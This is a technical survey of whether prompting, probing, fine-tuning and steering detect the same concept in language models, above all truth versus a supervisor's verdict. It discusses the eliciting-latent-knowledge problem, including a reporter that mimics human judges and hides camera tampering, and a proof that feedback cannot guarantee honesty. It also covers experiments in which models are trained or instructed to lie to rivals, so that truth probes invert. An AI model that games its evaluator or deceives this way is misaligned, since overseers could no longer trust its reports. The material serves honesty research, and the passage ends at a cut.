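# Whether prompting, probing, fine-tuning and steering track the same concept in a language model

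## The question, the four methods and three tests of sameness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Researchers commonly use four methods to find out what such a model represents, such as whether it distinguishes true sentences from false ones. They can ask the model in words (prompting), train a small classifier on the numbers inside the model (probing), train the model further (fine-tuning), or change the numbers inside it while it runs and observe how its answers change (steering). All four are elicitation methods, procedures for getting a model to reveal or act on something it represents. People often apply results from one method to another. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that steering methods frequently reuse a direction that came from a probe. Applying results across methods makes sense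 only if the methods lead to the same concept.

The statement "Male platypuses are venomous" is true, because males have a venomous spur on each hind leg. But the supervisor, the person whose judgements train or grade the model, might think no mammal is venomous and mark the statement false.

A model that knows a fair amount of biology would probably answer "true" when prompted. But if the researcher first asks it to play a pupil who wants this supervisor's approval, "false" becomes the more likely answer. A probe returns a number, which will be high if the probe learned to detect truth from its training examples and low if it learned something like "most people would agree with this". Fine-tuning on a few thousand of the supervisor's verdicts, nearly all of them correct, might produce a model that reports its own best estimate and answers "true", or one that has learned to reproduce the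 supervisor's verdicts and answers "false". In steering, the researcher shifts the model's activations along a direction that should represent truth and checks whether the model becomes more likely to affirm the claim about the spur. If the direction actually represents the supervisor's approval, the model will become less likely to affirm it.

For most statements, these distinctions don't matter. "Paris is in France" is true, and both the supervisor and the general public would agree, so a method would label it correctly whether it tracked the truth, the supervisor's judgment or public opinion.

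### Numbers inside the model

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. Activations change with the text, while the weights, which are the parameters set by training, stay the same.

Researchers usually take the activation at the end of a sentence to capture what the model has computed about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, based this choice on an experiment. They asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false, and replaced single activations with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activation at the city's name shifted the model's answer, as expected. Replacing the one at the statement's last word or full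 stop also shifted it, even though the two texts are identical there. Those activations seem to carry information about the statement as a whole.

A direction is a vector in the space of activations. A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation *h* by the matching number in a direction *w* and adding up the results, written *w · h*. Researchers find *w* from labelled examples, often with logistic regression, which fits the direction that best separates the two labels. A simpler option is the mean difference, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Steering replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* is the strength, and the later layers then run on the changed activation.

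AUROC and cosine similarity come up constantly. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so the score still carries the information but with the wrong sign. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product *a · b* divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it to check how well a single steering vector fits the individual pairs of examples used to compute it. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is nearly always between −0.05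 and 0.05, so a value of 0.3 means that two vectors are related but far from identical.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. Post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) notes that the responses people like are not always true. Prompting a commercial assistant therefore means questioning a model that human approval has already shaped.

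Developers also use fine-tuning as an elicitation method in the narrow sense. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. This raised their AUROC for detecting lies from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, so the models had learned to detect something narrower than lying. Prompting a larger model often did better on these other kinds.

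### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is the standard statement of the worry that training might produce the supervisor's verdict instead of the truth. It imagines a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The vault is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

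A diamond on its pedestal looks the same on camera as a convincing fake, or as a picture from a tampered-with camera. A strong enough search may well find actions that swap in a fake or tamper with the camera. The argument is that the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage so accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will answer just as honestly in the hard ones.

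Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal account into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep a record of what is at each point in space, whereas people think in terms of "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack", and a simple function is enough to turn one into the other. A supervisor simulator (their "human simulator") uses only the predicted footage and the actions, not the rest of the internal account, and answers with what a person looking at those would conclude. When the diamond is a fake, the honest reporter answers "no" and the supervisor simulator answers "yes".

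The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers in the easy cases, so both have the same loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes and the honest reporter does not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later write-up of a contest for solutions, illustrates the problem with two worlds that have the same camera image, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. An honest reporter can tell the two worlds apart, but the simulator must give the same answers in both.

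Better labels help only partly. Christiano and colleagues examine several proposals through a game between a "builder", who suggests a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a way it could fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an onlooker, and then labels the data using inside knowledge. This catches a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that draws the best conclusions available to any human, because that reporter would also detect the operator's tricks. The builder then gives people AI assistants to extend their understanding, and the breaker responds with a reporter that imitates people with assistants. That reporter fails only after training, when the system exploits something that even people with assistants do not understand.

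These arguments concern the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. The report leaves open how often a real model would turn out one way or the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, but this proof doesn't establish how often a model would be honest either. Measuring that requires experiments on cases where the candidate concepts give different answers.

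### Six concepts that usually coincide

The vault example separates two concepts, what is true and what a supervisor would accept. Researchers have encountered at least four more in experiments on language models.

- True: the statement matches the world. Marks and Tegmark restrict themselves to plain factual claims, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is false whoever says it and why.
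- Believed by the model: the model's own best estimate, right or wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it reports the value that the model's picture of the world makes most probable. A weather model with a jammed wind gauge has to infer the wind from its other measurements, and its honest answer may be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately and finds that larger models are more accurate but no more honest. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* suggests that probes for truth may really follow this estimate.
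- About to be said by the model: the answer that will come out, whatever the model's estimate. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that a fair test of a lie detector needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and that many of the models in use for such tests fail this requirement.
- Called for by the context: the answer that the instructions or the role prescribe. A model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when it plays Aristotle, an example from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*
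- Judged true by a supervisor: the answer that would earn a good mark. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect. A model that learns from those labels might learn which code is correct or which code the engineer would pass, and the difference shows only on bugs too subtle for the engineer.
- Commonly believed: what most people would say. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of 817 questions that mostly concern false beliefs and misconceptions, according to *HalluLens* (2025), so on its questions the popular answer and the true one tend to part. On simple facts they do not, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

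Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a language model to believe anything. Sturgeon and colleagues use "believed" as operational shorthand for what truth probes and follow-up questions reveal. Christiano and colleagues look for a similar practical sign, which is that the model correctly predicts an event's consequences while its answer denies the event.

"Called for by the context" and "about to be said" are the hardest pair to distinguish, because a competent model normally says what the context calls for. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that at least gives them separate labels. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to tell it to an ally and give a rival the opposite. If the bit is 1 and a rival asks, the truth is 1 and the prescribed answer is 0. The model's actual answer is also 0 unless it makes a mistake, so only mistakes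 can distinguish the prescribed answer from the actual one.

The likelihood of a text is another property that could be mistaken for its truth, and Marks and Tegmark did rule that one out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country in their model's output was France, which would make the sentence false. Across negated statements like this about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63, and probes that had learned only to recognise probable text did worse than chance on such data.

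### Three tests

Three tests of whether two methods track the same concept are more demanding than a comparison of overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is not enough because many of these concepts apply to the same ordinary examples.

The disagreement test compares the methods only on disagreement cases, which are examples that two candidate concepts label differently. It follows the design of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the arithmetic task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's examples could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two match in those examples. Mallen and colleagues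 therefore scored the probes in Bob's contexts, using only questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means that it follows Bob's.

Leaving out this step can hide large differences between probes. In Jayabahu's game, two probes were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.986 and the other had 0.080.

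The direction test checks whether the methods pick out the same direction in the model, usually by cosine similarity. Probing and steering already come with a direction, but for prompting and fine-tuning researchers have to construct one, for example by subtracting the average activation without the prompt from the average with it. In a study of historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues compared the direction for truth with the direction that separates falsehoods a character's era accepted from falsehoods it would have rejected. The cosine similarity was −0.003, which means that the directions for what the character would endorse and what is true are nearly orthogonal in that model.

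A low cosine is often hard to interpret, because two directions can differ even when both concern the same concept. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and another feature, such as the topic, along a direction that partly overlaps it. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression will tilt its probe away from the topic direction to reduce the interference. The mean difference makes no such correction, so the two methods give different directions for truth.

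The intervention test checks whether a change made with one method affects the results of another. One can steer along a probe's direction and see if the model's answers change, or fine-tune the model and see if a probe's scores change. Sturgeon and colleagues took the second approach, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character questions and answers for each historical persona. The model then gave the character's identity as its own 98% of the time, but the truth probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by just 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones.

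If a researcher adds *αv* to an activation *h* and applies a probe *w* at the same spot, the score becomes *w · h + α(w · v)*. The score rises whenever the two directions overlap, so we learn nothing about the model from the rise beyond their cosine. The test is informative only if the researcher measures the effect in later layers or in the model's answers.

### When the tests give different results

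Methods can pass one of these tests and fail another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, some by logistic regression and some by mean difference, and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally accurately. This is a weak form of the disagreement test, because the true statements in that set are mostly also the probable ones. Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements to make the model treat them as true. On their measure, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference direction scored 0.77. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they scored 0.55 and 0.58, so the result depends on the model as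 well as the method.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in three newer models. The direction that best detected truthful answers changed the models' preference for them only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, when both disrupted unrelated text equally.

Dissimilar directions can also produce similar behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for five traits in two ways, by mean difference and by taking the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts' scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation on any trait. They argue that later layers ignore many directions, so adding any of these to a steering vector doesn't change the output. The argument is mathematically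 sound, at least for small changes to the activations. The measurement is less convincing, because it compares the two sets of steered texts with each other, and they would also score alike if both vectors had very little effect.

Prompting and probing can agree on the direction and still give different answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose written verdicts scored 0.500, no better than guessing. The margin between the probabilities of its two possible answers scored 0.887, and a probe scored 0.964, so the written verdicts alone would wrongly suggest that the model had no information about the correct answer. The direction the model used to choose its answer was close to the probe's. Most of the loss came from the threshold at which the model switches from one answer to the other, which depended on the wording of the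 prompt.

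## Why agreeing labels leave the concept open

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 50 of them wrong. A researcher wants to find a rule that fits these labels, and two candidates are "true" and "judged true by the supervisor". If the researcher removes the 50 mislabeled statements, both rules fit the other 950 perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. Adding more statements that the supervisor labels correctly won't help, because both rules will fit those too.

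Aliasing occurs when two candidate labels agree on all the data available for fitting. The resulting rule then depends on the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others when several fit equally well.

If the researcher overlooks the mistakes and fits a rule to all 1,000 labels, the supervisor simulator matches 100% of them and the rule "true" matches 95%. If someone corrects the 50 wrong labels first, the percentages swap. Only the 50 statements on which the rules differ can help the researcher choose between them.

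The 100% figure assumes that the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If the supervisor believes that no mammal is venomous, a model can learn to predict the resulting errors. If the supervisor instead mislabels one statement in 20 at random, the best prediction of each label is the truth, so a simulator has no advantage on new statements over a model that reports the truth.

Testing the rule on held-out examples, which weren't used for fitting, doesn't reveal the problem if they come from the same source as the data used for fitting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on such held-out data. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields in which these predictors behaved very differently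 in deployment. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how neural networks learn. Training changes a network only in directions that reduce its error, so it doesn't favor either of two features that reduce the error equally.

Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the more tractable half of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, while one that needs a billion might require a rate of about one in a billion. But even perfect labels would fit both reporters equally well. They argue that a training method biased towards the honest reporter would also tolerate a small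 number of errors, so they prioritise the bias.

The argument applies to all four methods, although each uses different data. A probe is trained on labelled activations, fine-tuning uses graded answers, and a steering vector is computed from contrasting texts. A prompt consists of its wording and perhaps a few worked examples. If every example is both true and acceptable to the supervisor, the model's earlier training determines how it continues.

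### The same data, two fitting rules

A small invented example shows how a fitting rule can determine which of two concepts is found when their labels agree. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 if the supervisor judges the statement true and −1 otherwise. The activation has two numbers, *a · t* plus noise and *b · s* plus noise, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so the supervisor's verdict is the more salient feature. In the fitting data, *t* and *s* always agree.

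The average activation is (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. The mean difference is therefore (2, 4), or (1, 2) after halving, which changes only the scale. Without noise, a true statement that the supervisor judges false, like the one about the platypus, has activation (1, −2). Its score is 1 · 1 + 2 · (−2) = −3, so the probe labels it false, as the supervisor does. In general, the score for such statements is *a² − b²*, so the stronger feature determines the label.

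A linear discriminant is a fitting rule that accounts for noise. When the noise in the two numbers is independent, it divides each component of the mean difference by that component's noise variance. If the variance is 0.1 for the truth feature and 1 for the verdict feature, the direction becomes (1/0.1, 2/1) = (10, 2). The same statement then scores 10 · 1 + 2 · (−2) = 6, so this probe labels it true.

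| Statement | Activation without noise | Mean difference score | Discriminant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | (1, 2) | 5 | 14 |
| False, judged false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −14 |
| True, judged false | (1, −2) | −3 | 6 |
| False, judged true | (−1, 2) | 3 | −6 |

If the noise follows a bell curve, both probes have an AUROC above 0.999 on data like that used to fit them. On the disagreement cases, the mean difference has an AUROC for truth of 0.02 and the discriminant has one of 0.99. Jayabahu's two probes were equally accurate about allies but gave opposite results about rivals, which shows that a gap this large can occur in a real model.

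The discriminant has no special connection to truth. If we swap the two variances, its direction becomes (1, 20) and the platypus statement scores −39, which makes it "false" by a much larger margin than under the mean difference. The mean difference gives more weight to the stronger feature, and the discriminant gives more weight to the feature that is stronger relative to its noise, whichever concept the researcher had in mind.

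Correct labels on a few disagreement cases may not be enough either. Suppose the researcher keeps all 1,000 statements and corrects the 50 mistaken labels, and these cases are evenly split between true and false statements. The rule "true" now fits every label, and the simulator fits only 95%. But the probe uses the mean difference, which averages over the statements and doesn't minimise errors. The 50 cases only shrink its second component from 2 to 1.8, so the platypus statement scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 and the probe's answer still matches the supervisor's. In this example, the sign would change only if disagreement cases made up more than 37.5% of the data.

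Marks and Tegmark use both rules. For new statements of the same kind as the fitting data, they multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary and covary within each class. This correction gives the linear discriminant. They prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the same direction. For other kinds of statement they leave the correction out, because it adapts the probe to patterns of interference that new data may not share. That is sensible when the interfering feature, such as topic, varies independently of truth. But when the other feature is the supervisor's verdict and always agrees with truth in the fitting data, the uncorrected mean difference includes it in full.

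### What tips the balance in real probes

With real activations, even more probes can fit the same labels, because the activations usually have more dimensions than there are examples. With 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions, there is a space of at least 1,648 dimensions perpendicular to every activation in the fitting data. Adding a vector from that space to the probe changes none of its scores on those examples, although it may change the scores on new ones. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression could separate the examples perfectly for all 148 concepts it tested. In such cases, infinitely many directions label the examples correctly, and ordinary logistic regression trained by gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

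The choice of rule also affects accuracy on held-out data, more for some concepts than others. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) fitted probes for a range of concepts on 400 examples each, in models with 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. Linear discriminants and logistic regression gave nearly the same results. The discriminant's average AUROC was higher than the mean difference's by only 0.002 on 54 easy comparisons, but by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. The mean difference did worst on deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. These scores measure how well a probe reproduces the labels, so the better probe for deception could still be tracking something that accompanies deception in the data.

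Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied what happens as two concepts become harder to separate. They generated about 382,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made the concepts correlate by oversampling some combinations, such as positive sentences about science. They note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make separation possible in theory.

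In practice, the probes that Mueller and colleagues trained needed more than a couple of examples where the labels differed. They measured how closely each probe's score followed its own concept in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The results were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts, then got worse. Two evenly balanced yes-or-no labels with a correlation of 0.5 differ on a quarter of the examples, and at 0.9 they differ on 5%. The supervisor with 50 mistakes in 1,000 would be at about 0.9, well into the range where the probes got worse. The comparison is rough because sentiment and subject area each had more than two values.

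One method in the study didn't deteriorate even at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of activations and assumes that only a few concepts change within a pair. It scored below the probes until the correlation passed 0.9, but it shows that an assumption can help distinguish concepts when the data alone isn't enough.

Adding examples where two concepts' labels disagree can separate some pairs of concepts. In "The city of Beijing is in China", the statement is true and its two place names are closely associated, so a probe could learn either property. In "The city of Beijing is not in China", the association remains but the statement is false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when the training data included negated statements like this. But each added example separates only the concepts whose labels differ on it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained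 their truth probes on data from Marks and Tegmark, and still list as a limitation that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They are most concerned about falsehoods that a historical character would have accepted, because these sound more plausible than the false statements in the training data.

### Whether simplicity favours honesty

If an honest reporter and a supervisor simulator fit the labels equally well, a training method biased towards honest reporters might still select the honest one. Christiano and colleagues examine several such methods, starting with a penalty on complexity. This penalty might favour the honest reporter because it only has to translate each human concept into the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. But Christiano and colleagues object that the translation may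 become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious upper limit, while the simulator's complexity is fixed by human reasoning.

The paper illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to a few simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. To answer a question about an object honestly, the reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, which takes storage proportional to the number of cells. The simulator must store people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, and this storage grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be simpler than the honest reporter.

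Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computation time somewhat better. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, so an honest reporter can reuse the result, while a simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for each question. This advantage could last as models grow, but only if the training questions require reasoning that takes a lot of computation to imitate. If people can work out the answers easily, a simulator can produce them with little computation, and honest translation may still be slower when the predictor is very large. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could prevent this.

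None of this establishes which way ordinary fine-tuning is biased. The Game of Life example is constructed and provides little evidence about current language models, but it gives reason to doubt that a preference for simple rules will automatically select the honest one.

### A proof about feedback

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument about the two reporters into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between variables show what affects what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions, and one is the utility, the quantity that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker can see that variable. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no reading of it, so the reward cannot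 depend on it directly and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

Let *Y* be the variable in question, such as whether the sun was shining, and *D* the system's answer. In this notation, the answer *y* is truthful if *Y = y* in the real world, and honest if the system's own model of the world gives

*P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations)* for every possible value *y′*.

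An honest answer can be wrong because the system lacks information, as with the jammed wind gauge, or because its model of the world is faulty. Suppose a football referee believes that the linesmen, who are always right, have taken bribes. If the referee ignores them and disallows a good goal, the decision is honest but untruthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's best guesses are always correct if its capability is above some level and its observations determine the answer. Honest and truthful answers are then the same, which makes it attractive to reward true answers in training.

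But in practice, the reward comes from an evaluator who may be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues add a variable *E* for the evaluator's verdict and set the reward to 1 when *D = E* and 0 otherwise. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training questions, the most probable verdict given what the system sees differs from the most probable truth.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system assigns a 90% probability to the claim about the platypus being true and an 80% probability to the supervisor marking it false. The answer "true" would then earn the reward 20% of the time and "false" 80% of the time, so the system would maximise reward by answering "false", even though it assigns that answer a 90% probability of being wrong. Random slips don't have this effect. If the supervisor knew the truth but recorded the wrong verdict 5% of the time, "true" would earn the reward 86%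 of the time and remain the better answer.

Their first theorem about evaluators generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally on the training data is dishonest, because it gives the answer the evaluator would approve. Real networks are not perfect optimisers, so how closely they copy such mistakes has to be measured. Researchers have studied this by training models on a weaker model's labels.

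The second theorem, the impossibility result, removes the mistakes from training. The evaluator is always right there but would be wrong in some situation outside the training data. The proof compares two utility functions:

- *U* rewards the answer that is most probably true.
- *Ũ* rewards the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.

While the evaluator is right, the same answers are optimal under both *U* and *Ũ*, so a system that maximises *Ũ* everywhere also performs perfectly in training by the standard of *U*. In the new situation the evaluator is wrong, and the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer. If training could return any system that performs optimally on the training data, it could return this one. Such training therefore can't guarantee an honest system, even when every piece of feedback is correct. The proof rests on a more general lemma, which covers any two goals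 that call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere.

### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem relies mainly on the assumption that training does not favour one system over another that is equally capable. If training might return any system that behaves optimally on the training data, we only have to show that one of those systems is a simulator. The example of the 950 agreeing statements already shows this informally. The formal version clarifies which conditions matter and shows that correct feedback alone cannot make the method work.

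Friedl and colleagues call a training algorithm indifferent if, for all its developers know, it may return either system. Ordinary training may not be indifferent in a literal sense. Both fitting rules in the two-feature example, for instance, return the same direction every time, given the same data. On this reading, the theorem concerns what developers can be sure of, and it is compatible with a training method that produces simulators 99% of the time or only 1% of the time. It would not apply to a method that developers knew to favour honest systems.

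Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system's model of the world contains the same variables as the real environment, and that developers and system share a language in which each question refers to one of these variables. This may make the problem easier than it really is, because it excludes cases like the vault, where the predictor might have no single variable for "the diamond is in the vault". If the variables differ, it may not be clear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues prove their theorems only for questions about the value of a variable, and they define honesty as giving a best guess, which leaves out how confident the system is.

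The impossibility result applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so constraining a model's internal computation may get around it. Fel and colleagues tried this on images of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could succeed by using either one. They found a direction for the background in the classifier's activations and added a training penalty on how strongly the classifier's output responds to changes along that direction. The classifiers then reached the highest attainable accuracy even on the worst-performing group of images, so the penalty settled which feature they relied on, which the labels had left open.

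To do the same for truth, a researcher would need a direction that represents the supervisor's verdict but not truth. Statements on which the verdict and truth agree aren't enough to find one, because the same labels fit both. The researcher would also need some statements on which the supervisor is known to be wrong, or an assumption about how the model represents the two concepts.

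## Whether supervised probes read the truth or the expected answer

A researcher who builds a supervised probe for truth chooses the labelled statements, the layer and token to read, and the fitting rule. More than one concept can fit the labels, and the fitting rule determines which one the probe tracks, as in the two-feature example. The layer and token affect which of these concepts is easiest to read.

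*Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes a general procedure for reading concepts from activations, suggests using the last token before the model's answer when the text is a question. A probe at that token could also pick up what the model is about to say. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that linear probes at that position could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False" under three different instructions.

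*Representation Engineering* treats a probe's accuracy, even on new data, as evidence only of correlation, and calls for experiments that stimulate, suppress or remove the activity the probe found.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In Jayabahu's game, the model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. For example, the system prompt might set an access flag to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should then answer K to an ally and L to a rival. The letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one particular letter.

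Jayabahu used two methods to produce models that lie to rivals. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. The original version gave 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and deducted points for the opposite answers. For the other models, Jayabahu left the weights unchanged and instructed them to lie to rivals.

For each model, Jayabahu typically ran 1,000 trials and saved the activations at the last token of the prompt. Jayabahu then trained one probe to predict the true bit from ally trials only (the ally-fitted probe) and another to predict it from ally and rival trials together (the mixed-fitted probe), and tested both on the same held-out set of about 150 rival trials.

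### Why the two scores sum to one

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same number. Fitting a truth probe on these trials is therefore the same calculation as fitting a prescribed-answer probe, and gives the same direction.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 when the true bit is 0, and 0 when the true bit is 1. Let *s₁* be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and *s₀* its score on one whose true bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the two AUROCs are:

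- for truth: *P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)*
- for the prescribed answer: *P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)*

Either *s₁* is larger, or *s₀* is larger, or they are equal, so the two lines add up to 1. Suppose the probe scores two trials with true bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two with true bit 0 at 0.3 and 0.9. In only one of the four pairs, 0.4 against 0.3, does the trial with true bit 1 score higher, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

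This identity follows from the labels and would hold for any model. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of model and layer, which only confirmed that the code worked. But it changes how we should read some reported failures. In this game, a truth probe fitted on honest contexts that scores an AUROC of 0.01 when the model deceives also detects the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.99, so the low score does not by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

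### What the two probes scored

The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B, which lied on every rival trial after reinforcement learning. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 over three training runs. The probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the truth could still be decoded from that layer.

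| Model | Lies to rivals | Truthful to allies | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 99.8–100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 100% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 100% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
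| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 100% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The inversion appears only in the later layers. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The two probes' directions also become less similar with depth. In the reward-trained Gemma model, their cosine similarity was above 0.95 up to layer 16 and 0.53 at the last layer. If the mixed-fitted probe were just the ally-fitted one with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1.

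The ally-fitted probe did not invert in the last two rows of the table. These models gave every rival the same value instead of learning to lie to rivals. That value was false about half the time because the bit was 0 about half the time. The two Llama models started from the same weights and played the same game, and their training differed only in step size and batch size.

These exceptions suggest that an inverted probe follows the answer the model is about to give rather than the answer the game prescribes, which the fitting data alone can't distinguish. For the two models with a fixed answer, a probe that followed the prescribed answer would still score near 0, and neither model's probe did. An instructed Mistral model in a simpler version of the game supports the same conclusion. It lied to every rival, but its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970 for truth. That model also gave allies the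 wrong answer 47% of the time, so its own answers on ally trials often did not match the labels, and a probe that followed them would have fitted badly.

The instructed Gemma model fits this reading less well. About 20% of its answers to rivals were true, so a score that copied its answers would have an AUROC for truth of about 0.20, but the probe's was 0.015. The probe might instead follow how strongly the model leans towards each answer, which could rank the trials more consistently than the answers themselves. Scoring the probe against both the prescribed and the actual answers on trials where the model makes a mistake could settle this, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

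### What mixed fitting leaves unproved

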